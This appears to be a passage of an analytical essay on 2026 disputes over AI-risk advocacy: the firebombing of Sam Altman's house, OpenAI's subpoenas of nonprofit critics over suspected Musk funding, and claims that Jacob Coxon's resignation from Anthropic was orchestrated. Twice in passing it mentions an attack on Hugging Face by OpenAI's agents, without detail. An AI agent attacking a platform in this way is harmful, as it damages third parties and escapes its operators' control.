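Moreno-Gama did read and write about extinction from AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes his Substack posts from early 2026 about death, destiny and existential risk. It also reports that he posted 34 messages over a couple of years on PauseAI's public Discord, the chat server whose unhappier members LeCun had written about. His username was "Butlerian Jihadist", after the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* cites a Wall Street Journal report that he also called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors have charged with killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

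Thirty-four messages over two years works out to one or two a month, on a server open to the public. Transformer mentions no other tie to PauseAI. The group said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Any organisation in its position would say so, and the statement isn't strong evidence about what its members had been telling each other. The same is true of posts on a group's open forum as evidence that the group approves of what the poster later does. Ward says that her client had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. If true, that makes it harder to say that the forum taught him to be violent.

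### Altman's post and Lehane's interview

After the attack, Altman published a blog post with a photo of his husband and their young son. He hoped the photo would dissuade the next person from throwing a firebomb at them, whatever that person thought of him. He mentioned a New Yorker profile, published a few days earlier at a time of great anxiety about AI, which he called "incendiary". Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, quotes him musing about "the power of words and narratives". The profile was largely about whether Altman is honest, so he was referring to a magazine's words about him, not to anybody's forecast of human extinction. In the same post he wrote that the fear and anxiety about AI "is justified" and that "it will not all go well".

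Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, spoke to the San Francisco Standard the following week. Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes the methods of Lehane, a former Clinton White House operative. He once told an audience at Amherst College that people who attack you should pay "some type of price", at least by having their motives exposed. That history is a reason to check his claims, though it doesn't make them wrong.

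He described two extremes. One group expects AI to be the greatest thing ever, with everyone living in beachside homes and painting watercolours. The other, "which I would call the doomers", has "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He said some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible", that putting such ideas out there does "have consequences", and that this was "not fun and games". He also said the industry needed to do a much better job of explaining why AI would be good for people and their families, and complained of extreme predictions that hadn't come true.

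*OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026), the fullest account of the interview, puts these remarks in the context of forecasts of mass unemployment, several of which came from the AI industry. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. On that reading, "consequences" includes the public's growing dislike of AI, and the irresponsible speakers include Lehane's peers. Gizmodo and Wright take him to mean the firebombing, which seems fair because he gave the interview within days of it. But in the remarks they quote, Lehane doesn't say that any particular critic caused the attack.

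"Dark view of humanity" is an odd description, though. Yudkowsky has a dark view of superintelligence, and he wants humanity to survive it.

Others were blunter than Lehane. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, tweeted that the attack was "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He did so within eight days of the crime, well before the suspect had entered a plea. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, had the most evidence for her claim. She went through the suspect's Discord posts and concluded that existential-risk rhetoric had shaped "a long radicalization process".

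### What the causal claim needs

The most modest version of the claim that the warnings led to the attack is that they gave Moreno-Gama his subject and his targets. His writings support that fairly well. A stronger version is that he wouldn't have attacked anyone if he had never come across them. His health matters here, because psychosis might explain why he acted at all while his reading explains why he went to Altman's house. It would help to know whether the illness or the reading came first, and what his posts were like before he became ill. The court case may bring some of that out, but the court has to decide what he did and intended, not who influenced him.

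The claim relevant to public debate is the more general one that warnings of extinction make violence more likely. A single attack can't show whether they do. Suppose that ten million people have taken in the message that AI might kill everyone, and one of them throws a firebomb. The attack would look the same whether the message had doubled the chance of it or had no effect. To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare people heavily exposed to the warnings with similar people who weren't, or count attacks on AI companies over several years and sort them by motive.

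Transformer draws a rough comparison with the climate movement, which warned the public about existential stakes for decades without producing the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is weaker evidence against a small effect, because Transformer gives no figures and few climate campaigners say that a handful of named companies may kill everybody within years.

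Krishnan's "logical outcome" is a different sort of claim, about what follows from the book's argument. Transformer spells out the reasoning he presumably has in mind, that if a machine is about to kill everyone, burning down one executive's house might look like the lesser evil. But that reasoning holds only if the arson would prevent the catastrophe. OpenAI would have found another chief executive, and the other labs would have carried on. Halt advocates who say that all the labs are in one race that only governments can end are giving their readers a reason not to attack anyone.

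### Whether the warnings are true

None of this shows whether AI is dangerous, and neither did the distress on PauseAI's server. If a newspaper correctly reports that a factory is poisoning a river, the report is still correct after a reader attacks the factory's owner.

Altman suggests in his post that words may have contributed to the attack, but he separately says that the fear is justified. In his interview, Lehane mixes the two issues by complaining both that extreme predictions have consequences and that they haven't come true. Angelo supports the second complaint with a study of 6,000 executives, most of whom had seen little effect from AI on their operations, and with the 4.3% US unemployment rate that March. Like Huang's figures, this evidence concerns only the job forecasts, whereas the suspect wrote about extinction.

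### The replies

Gizmodo responded to Lehane that the labs' own leaders had been the doomers when it suited them. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He later described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us" and signed the 2023 extinction statement. Amodei said in 2026 that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to wield it.

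Gizmodo's charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't refute the claim that frightening talk leads to violence. If anything, Gizmodo accepts that claim and blames different people. Given the quotations, though, the claim can't apply only to outside critics. A warning from someone who is building the technology probably frightens people more than the same warning from a protester, so if words are to blame, Altman's are partly to blame too.

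Critics also brought up an Illinois bill on AI companies' liability that OpenAI had backed. They argued that a company so worried about the consequences of other people's words should be as willing to answer for the consequences of its products. That may be a good argument about the bill, but it is irrelevant to the motive for the firebombing.

Some OpenAI employees also disagreed with Lehane publicly. There had been tension between the company's researchers and its policy team before. In 2024, according to Lapowsky, a group of staff signed an open letter supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. The employees' dissent makes it hard to attribute Lehane's view to everyone at the company. It doesn't settle whether he was right, because his colleagues don't know any better than he does what motivated a stranger in Texas.

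On the causal claim, Wright thinks it is legitimate to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely, and that the answer can help conscientious people choose their words. But he thinks nobody is morally responsible for acts they neither advocated nor meant to encourage. He also proposes another cause, which is that people who fear AI see rich men with a stake in the industry use podcasts and super PACs to win the argument over regulation, and conclude that ordinary politics is closed to them. He sees no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight than that perception in explaining the attack.

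Moreno-Gama did write about extinction, though, according to prosecutors and reporters, and none of the passages they quote mention lobbying. Wright's cause may matter more to the wider anger, and two other incidents suggest that this anger doesn't depend on existential risk. Shortly before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indiana city councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a sign that read "no data centers". Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over a shooting near Altman's house and later released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and their motive, if any, is unclear.

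The people who cheered the firebombing online were mostly from outside the AI safety world. Transformer found that AI safety insiders were quick to condemn it, while Instagram users asked where to contribute to a bail fund. Approving of a crime online is very different from committing one, but a would-be attacker looking for encouragement would have found more of it on Instagram than in PauseAI's statements.

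Lehane's point about responsible speech is strongest for words that recommend an act. John Sherman, who campaigns on AI risk, once said on a podcast that people ought to respond to the AI race by marching on the labs and burning them down. The Center for AI Safety, which had hired him as its director of public engagement a little over two weeks earlier, parted ways with him when the clips surfaced. Sherman said that he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. There is no sign that Moreno-Gama heard him. But a listener could follow Sherman's sentence as an instruction, unlike an estimate that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone. A movement can avoid language like his without giving up any of its forecasts.

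## OpenAI's subpoenas and the suggestion that Musk was behind its critics

In August 2025, eight months before the attack on Altman's house, OpenAI's lawyers were sending subpoenas for documents to small nonprofits that had criticized the company. Among other things, they wanted to know whether Elon Musk was paying these groups. Calling someone a doomer is easy and commits the speaker to very little. Responding to a subpoena takes the recipient time and lawyers' fees, but the question of who paid whom at least has a factual answer.

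### Musk's lawsuit and Encode's brief

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million in its early years and left in 2018. In 2023 he started a competitor, xAI. He sued OpenAI in February 2024. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) summarizes his complaint that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" and enriched themselves when they added a for-profit arm to the nonprofit.

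By 2025 OpenAI was also trying to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. Critics feared that the nonprofit would lose much of its control over the company and much of its share of the company's value. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan and could have objected to it.

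Encode took Musk's side on part of this by filing an amicus brief, in which an outsider offers the judge an argument without joining the case. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring, says the brief dealt only with whether stopping the restructuring would be in the public interest. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post that is very hostile to OpenAI, reproduces Page's comments along with the other main documents and statements from the dispute.

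In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and OpenAI refused. On 9 April OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims against him, which a Law360 headline called a countersuit over "relentless" harassment. The counterclaims made Musk's conduct towards OpenAI part of the case.

### How a group that nobody is suing can get a subpoena

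A subpoena is a court-backed order to testify or hand over documents. In American federal civil cases, lawyers for either side can issue one without asking a judge first. They do so during discovery, the stage before a trial when each side collects evidence, and they can send one to anybody likely to have something relevant. If two companies are fighting over a payment, for example, one may subpoena the bank, a third party that nobody is accusing of anything.

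The rules limit this power. The material must bear on a claim or defence in the case, the demand must be proportionate to what is at stake, and the lawyers must take reasonable steps to avoid burdening the recipient unduly. A recipient who thinks a demand goes too far can object in writing, and then doesn't have to hand anything over unless the other side gets a judge to order it. A judge may never read a subpoena unless somebody objects and the other side persists, so an excessive demand can arrive looking as official as a reasonable one.

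The First Amendment gives advocacy groups some extra protection by limiting when the law can make an association reveal its supporters. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. Page concludes that companies have no general right to find out who funds their critics, but that OpenAI's counterclaims gave it a right to evidence from third parties about harassment by Musk, provided that its requests were narrow and well founded. If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack OpenAI, evidence of those payments would have qualified.

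### What OpenAI demanded

NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas, as Landymore notes in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Hayden Field's (2025) report for The Verge, names the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute among the recipients. Page lists Encode, The Midas Project, the legal group LASST and the campaign group Eko. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which opposed the restructuring, also received a subpoena.

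According to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025), Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and the other to him. A sheriff's deputy delivered them as Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the list of requests so that people could judge it for themselves. The list's wording ("You or ENCODE") suggests that it comes from the subpoena addressed to Calvin.

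| Request | What OpenAI asked for | Did it have to involve Musk or Meta? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any role Musk or his associates had in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Documents on any coordination with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in Encode's work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes, or the institute |
| 3 | Communications with the same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes, or the institute |
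| 4 | Documents on any gift, grant, loan or investment from Musk, actual or merely considered | Yes |
| 5 | Every source of Encode's funding, with names, amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | All documents about OpenAI's governance and any change to it | No |
| 7 | All documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, including any on coordination with Musk | No |
| 8 | Documents on any role Musk had in an open letter about the restructuring | Yes |
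| 9 | All documents about the February 2025 bid, or any other attempt to buy OpenAI | Mostly |

In August 2025, California legislators were still debating SB 53, now the state's law on transparency at frontier labs. Encode had helped draft it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Request 7 therefore covered Calvin's messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about a bill that would regulate OpenAI.

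OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, whose founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, had published a 50-page report called *The OpenAI Files*. On 19 August his roommate texted him that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal documents. OpenAI wanted a list of the group's funders and everything it held on OpenAI's governance and investors. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about the restructuring. Page says the requests to LASST covered two other California bills, one of them SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024.

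### What the recipients answered

Calvin said that Musk doesn't fund Encode, had nothing to do with SB 53 and had never spoken to the group. Encode formally objected and told OpenAI it would hand over no documents. In October 2025, Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that OpenAI's lawyers "have not said anything since". Kwon gave a similar account, writing that Encode's lawyer denied having any material in response to some requests and refused to answer others, that the exchanges were civil, and that discovery had since closed.

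Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He wrote that The Midas Project had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and that it had once said Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". Both men's denials are some evidence, even though they were under suspicion, because they made specific claims in public during a lawsuit, when a single bank record could have disproved them. Page adds that all the groups on his list have publicly criticized Musk. That makes it less likely that they speak for him, though a donor can support a group that dislikes him.

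### Kwon's explanation

Kwon, an OpenAI executive, was defending his own company's conduct. He said Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit. Encode, whose funding "has not been fully disclosed", was one of the first outsiders to file in Musk's support, and Kwon found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk. He said OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether Encode was working with "third parties who have a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He wrote that a group that inserts itself into a lawsuit becomes subject to the ordinary legal process, that a subpoena assigns no fault, and that a group with no relevant information can reply that it has none.

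He later gave the same reason for subpoenaing Johnston. He said that after Musk sued, several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", ran campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, says that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funders, and that the public should know whether those funders own stakes in OpenAI's competitors.

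Some of OpenAI's suspicion was reasonable. Musk owned a competitor, was suing OpenAI, and had tried to buy it six months earlier. Advocacy groups do sometimes have hidden sponsors, and a judge reading a friend-of-the-court brief has an interest in knowing whether one of the parties paid for it. Even Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who criticized the subpoenas, wrote that Musk was "certainly out to get us" and had "an extensive reach".

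Sharing Musk's position is weak evidence of being funded by him. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, called Kwon's reasoning ridiculous because most people in AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring. If so, a safety group would probably oppose it whether or not Musk was paying, so its opposition is almost no evidence of payment. Page notes that Delaware's attorney general also filed a brief in the case, and he joked that her subpoena must be on its way.

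Johnston replied to the remark about a "suddenly" formed group by saying that The Midas Project was 19 months old. That puts its founding around March 2024, soon after Musk sued, so Kwon's timeline is not far off. But many people were becoming interested in watching AI companies after ChatGPT's release, and Johnston probably didn't need Musk to give him the idea.

OpenAI also saw a possible link to Musk's car company in the fact that CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The couple who own the house told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after their street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

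### Breadth, timing and cost

Kwon's account fits some of the requests much better than others. Requests 1 to 4 and request 8 concern Musk and a few others whom OpenAI evidently associated with him. Mowshowitz, who thought the whole exercise paranoid, didn't fault request 4, on donations from Musk. But request 7 covered every document on SB 53, "including" any on coordination with Musk, so mentioning him didn't narrow the request. OpenAI didn't need all those documents to learn whether Musk had helped with the bill.

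Kwon answered that "all" is standard language, and that each side's lawyers then negotiate over what the recipient will actually produce. Lawyers do often ask for more than they expect to get, but his defence is weaker here because the negotiation apparently never took place. Calvin says that OpenAI never replied to his objection. Kwon wrote that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered, but he doesn't mention any attempt to narrow the requests or to have a judge enforce them. Both accounts are consistent with OpenAI having decided that a denial was all it needed, or with it having cared less about the answers than about the effect of asking.

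Kwon also argued that Encode had entered the lawsuit. Page objects that filing an amicus brief doesn't make a group a party, that nonprofits file such briefs all the time, and that companies very rarely subpoena them for it. He adds that LASST, The Midas Project and Eko hadn't filed one. Like Encode, though, all three had campaigned against the restructuring. Page also says OpenAI could have found information about Encode's funding in the group's brief. Kwon could still be right that the disclosure was incomplete, since a brief can identify who paid for it without listing all of a group's donors.

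Page isn't neutral, since he had worked with several of the recipients on a letter against the restructuring. Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving this way. He called the tactics "scorched-earth", which Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought extremely hyperbolic. Lee also offered a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them, though he didn't think that would excuse the company. That explanation is less likely because Kwon published the lawyers' demands as proof that they were reasonable, and someone who discovers that his lawyers have overreached doesn't usually do that.

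The timing of the subpoenas looked bad to the recipients. OpenAI demanded Encode's messages about SB 53 while the bill was still under negotiation, and the governor signed it at the end of September. Johnston thought OpenAI might have been trying to overwhelm his group with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general ruled on the restructuring. Calvin believed OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics and imply that Musk was behind all of them.

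Kwon denied that the subpoenas were connected to SB 53, which he said OpenAI hadn't opposed. But the company had written to the governor proposing that California treat a lab as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice, and Calvin thought this would have exempted OpenAI from much of the law. The court's schedule can also explain when the subpoenas were sent, because lawyers have to send them before discovery closes, and it had closed by mid-October. But the schedule doesn't explain why the lawyers included SB 53 in their requests.

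Neel Nanda, a researcher at rival lab Google DeepMind, raised another problem. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and the people who had talked to Encode about it probably included current and former OpenAI staff. If Calvin had complied, OpenAI could have read what they said. Even though Encode handed over nothing, people who heard about the subpoenas might hesitate to talk to a watchdog.

The recipients were very small compared with OpenAI. Encode had three full-time employees, and Sneha Revanur, who founded it at 15, was still in college. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, said it was "terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you". Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. Kwon disputed part of this account, saying that sheriff's deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand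 to arrange a time.

Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after news reports about its part in the lawsuit, and that making an organisation uninsurable is one way to constrain its speech. This is his account, not the brokers', and he had helped to create the news coverage by speaking out. OpenAI probably didn't foresee the brokers' reaction, but being uninsured is a real problem for a one-person charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* lists the subpoenas among the things that have unsettled leaders of other charities, some of whom might otherwise seek money from OpenAI's foundation.

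### Objections from inside OpenAI

Achiam was OpenAI's head of mission alignment when Calvin published his account on 10 October 2025. He responded the same day in a personal capacity, writing "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" that "this doesn't seem great". He took no position on SB 53 and didn't accuse anyone of bad faith. He argued that a company that wants people to trust it with advanced AI can lose that trust if it even seems to be targeting "the little guy", and that there was plenty of public material to use against Musk. He compared the episode with an earlier scandal over agreements that kept departing staff from criticizing the company, which he said OpenAI had recognized as a mistake and corrected.

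Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. She had clashed with Altman, so her criticism is less surprising than that of Achiam, who had something to lose by speaking out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about such tactics.

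### What the court allowed

On 29 August 2025, ten days after Johnston received the papers, a magistrate judge temporarily blocked OpenAI from further discovery about Musk's $97.4 billion offer. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reports that this included questions about any part Meta and Zuckerberg played in the offer. OpenAI was asking the nonprofits about some of the same matters, especially in request 9, but the judge postponed the questions without finding them improper. Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for how it conducted discovery against Musk. Mowshowitz treats this as a rebuke over the nonprofits, which is more than Calvin claimed.

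Neither Calvin nor Kwon describes any ruling on Encode's subpoena. Encode objected, OpenAI did not pursue the matter and discovery ended, so the parties never tested in court whether a company may ask an advocacy group for all its donors and all its correspondence about a bill on the grounds that the group filed a brief.

### Kwon's letter of April 2026

The attorneys general of California and Delaware decided in October 2025 not to object to the restructuring, after OpenAI had made commitments about its governance. A few weeks before the trial in Musk's case, Kwon wrote to ask them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk. The letter was dated 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware* quotes him as saying that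 the question was whether the industry had room for a company like OpenAI, or must leave the field to "Mr. Musk and his co-conspirators". California's attorney general said his office was reviewing the letter.

Press coverage of the letter describes accusations against Musk and Meta but none against nonprofits. Gizmodo's *In letter, OpenAI reportedly says Elon Musk and Meta are coordinating attacks* cites the Sacramento Bee, which read the letter as alleging that Musk and Zuckerberg had colluded while Musk looked for damaging information about Altman. Lehane told CNBC that the two men's conduct was "sharply worthy of investigation". These are allegations by OpenAI, which was about to face Musk in court.

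In an August 2025 filing, OpenAI said that Musk had tried to bring Zuckerberg into his bid for OpenAI and that Zuckerberg hadn't joined, The American Bazaar reported. Texts between the two about possibly buying OpenAI together later came out at the trial. Musk's approach to one of OpenAI's rivals makes it more plausible that he would have looked for allies elsewhere, but it concerned an acquisition and is poor evidence that he paid a charity with one employee.

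OpenAI's questions about hidden backers continued on 7 April, when one of its lawyers wrote to the talent agency WME, telling it to disclose its work for Musk and to say whether it was working with Meta or other competitors. Jones (2026) reports in *OpenAI goes after Ari Emanuel’s WME in Musk legal drama* that WME was sending out press releases for one of Musk's lawyers, and that its head, Ari Emanuel, had played a part in the bid for OpenAI. These ties gave OpenAI more reason for suspicion than it had with Encode, which had no comparable connection to Musk.

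### The verdict, and whether Musk had paid anyone

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that California allows three years for claims about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding at once and said substantial evidence supported it. Because the claims were late, the jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's mission.

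William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". But suing too late doesn't show why Musk sued. Musk called the finding "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact. Encode's brief supported Musk with an argument about the public interest in the restructuring, and his missing a deadline doesn't make that argument wrong.

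The jury also did not have to decide who paid OpenAI's critics. The lawyers put hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and notes into evidence, and the CNN, CBS and Tom's Hardware reports of the verdict mention no payment from Musk to any of the nonprofits. This is weak evidence that there were no payments, because short news stories leave a lot out. It is a little stronger given that OpenAI would have had good reason to publicize one. In his October posts, Kwon gave reasons for asking about the critics' funding but no evidence of a payment from Musk.

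One recipient, the Future of Life Institute, did receive money from Musk. He gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial in January 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI but before the company existed. That is presumably why OpenAI's lawyers named the institute beside Musk and Meta in their requests to Encode. The gift also makes a joke in Mowshowitz's post too sweeping, that the idea of Musk funding AI safety nonprofits is amusing because his foundation gives away so little. But it came a decade before the subpoenas and nine years before the lawsuit. To show that Musk was behind the campaign against the restructuring, OpenAI would have needed evidence of a recent payment, or messages in which he or his staff discussed the campaign with the people running it.

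## Who pays the critics, and who pays their accusers

OpenAI's lawyers had looked for evidence that Musk was funding the company's critics. In September 2026 a new critic drew far more attention than the earlier ones, and his accusers pointed to a different donor, whose grants were public.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had helped train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September in a thread on X. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread had more than 115 million views a day later, and eventually more than 170 million.

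In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had spent four months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still holds shares in OpenAI. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it do so. He also called the word "doom" "kind of silly". His thread reported what his colleagues believed and added his own forecast, but exposed no secret.

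### Sacks's case

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said on the All-In podcast that the resignation looked orchestrated, as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. He spoke as both an official and an investor. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog hostile to him, describes his AI and cryptocurrency investments as extensive. The podcast is influential enough that Basu (2026) used its name to describe the president's policy in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*.

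Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) includes a French translation of Sacks's remarks. Sacks said that Coxon's account had almost no followers and no earlier posts, and that somebody must have briefed the Wall Street Journal in advance because it published its story minutes before the thread appeared. He said three well-funded groups passed the thread on within 15 minutes, and he named Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for federal rules, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and had just appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. According to Sacks, all three groups take money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also helped lead Anthropic's Series A, an early investment round.

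He also complained that Coxon had brought no data or documents, which is true.

The newsletter Amuse on X, a partisan source that agrees with Sacks, reports that the Journal's story appeared at 7:46 p.m. and the thread at 8:04 p.m. It says the fourteenth person to share the thread with a comment, about 27 minutes after it appeared, worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving. It also says Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million round in May 2021. The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* describes a premeditated effort that also includes the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an open letter from lab employees.

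### How much of the launch somebody planned

The Journal had its story ready, so somebody clearly planned the publicity. Reporters routinely agree to embargoes, which require them to hold a story until a set time.

Stronger evidence came later from the news site Pirate Wires. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, it spoke to two people familiar with the matter and saw an email in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. Yet when Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he answered "Not at all". If the report is right, that answer was misleading at best, and a fair reason to trust his account of the launch less. Neither he nor the firm immediately replied to Pirate Wires, which didn't dispute his claims about AI. DEY.'s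 clients have included both Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, so it has worked for both sides of the argument over extinction.

The quick reposts are harder to interpret. Coxon or a publicist may have told Calvin, Wildeford and Kokotajlo to expect the thread. The three could also have seen the Journal's story, which had been public for 18 minutes, and looked for the thread themselves. Either way, they are professional advocates, who can be expected to share a message they agree with.

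To show that a funder was running an operation, the accusers would need a message from Tallinn or his staff, or some sign that the grants depended on posts like these. Amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. The claim that Anthropic was behind the thread is even weaker. Companies that wanted the publicity could let their staff talk about extinction, but Mowshowitz points out in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that labs discourage this, and that the most worried employees keep having to resign in order to talk.

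The network alone also can't explain the size of the audience. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with the audiences for earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Tallinn was already funding AI safety groups when both posts appeared. In the meantime, the public had turned against data centres and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues more crudely that if a fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image.

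But Lichtenberg also describes cascades, in which people come to believe something because they keep seeing others say it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can start one, so three early reposts may have mattered more than one would expect from so few.

### The grants

The claim centres on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes a list of every recipient and amount. Here is how the figures in Amuse on X compare with that list.

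| Group | What Amuse on X cites | What the fund lists | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode (Calvin) | $516,000 in 2025 | $516,000 in 2025, and $50,000 in 2024 to Encode Justice, its earlier name | Yes |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | More than $2 million in 2025, and $505,000 in 2024 | $1,535,000 plus a $500,000 matching pledge in 2025, $505,000 in 2024, and $1,305,000 in 2026 | Yes, but the pledge had a condition |
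| AI Policy Network (Wildeford) | $1.635 million in 2025 to the AI Policy *Institute* | Nothing under the network's name from 2024 to 2026; $1,635,000 to the institute in 2025 | Right sum, different organisation |

Sacks was right about two of the three groups he named. The AI Policy Network and the AI Policy Institute may be connected, but neither the newsletter nor the fund's list shows that money given to one reached the other. The matching pledge required AI Futures to raise the same amount from other donors by 30 June 2026.

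Encode's $516,000 grant would pay for a large part of an organisation with three full-time employees. But the two confirmed grants, to Encode and AI Futures, together account for only about 7% of the $34.33 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports 89 recipients and puts the share of funding for AI at 86%.

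That breadth makes a common funder weaker evidence of coordination. If one fund supports most of a small field, any three people in the field who share a post will probably have that funder in common. Similarly, three British physicists who praise the same telescope are likely to have had grants from the same research council, but that wouldn't show that the council told them to praise it.

Tallinn doesn't pick the groups alone, either. In 2025 twelve "recommenders" estimated how much good more money would do at each applicant. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each of them and could then adjust the final sums. The Stanford Review says that he founded and leads the fund, but by the fund's own account, the mathematician Andrew Critch established it with Tallinn's support, and its first $2 million or so came from an organisation that Tallinn had funded. The error is small, since Tallinn paid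 for the whole 2025 round.

Sacks called the people involved a close-knit community, and the list of recommenders supports this. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, was a recommender in a round that gave Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, $1.6 million, most of it in matching pledges, though other recommenders were responsible for nearly all of that sum. A three-person panel that included Zvi Mowshowitz recommended $504,000 of Encode's $516,000. Mowshowitz's newsletter had taken Encode's side against OpenAI, so his role on the panel is relevant to readers of his posts about Encode.

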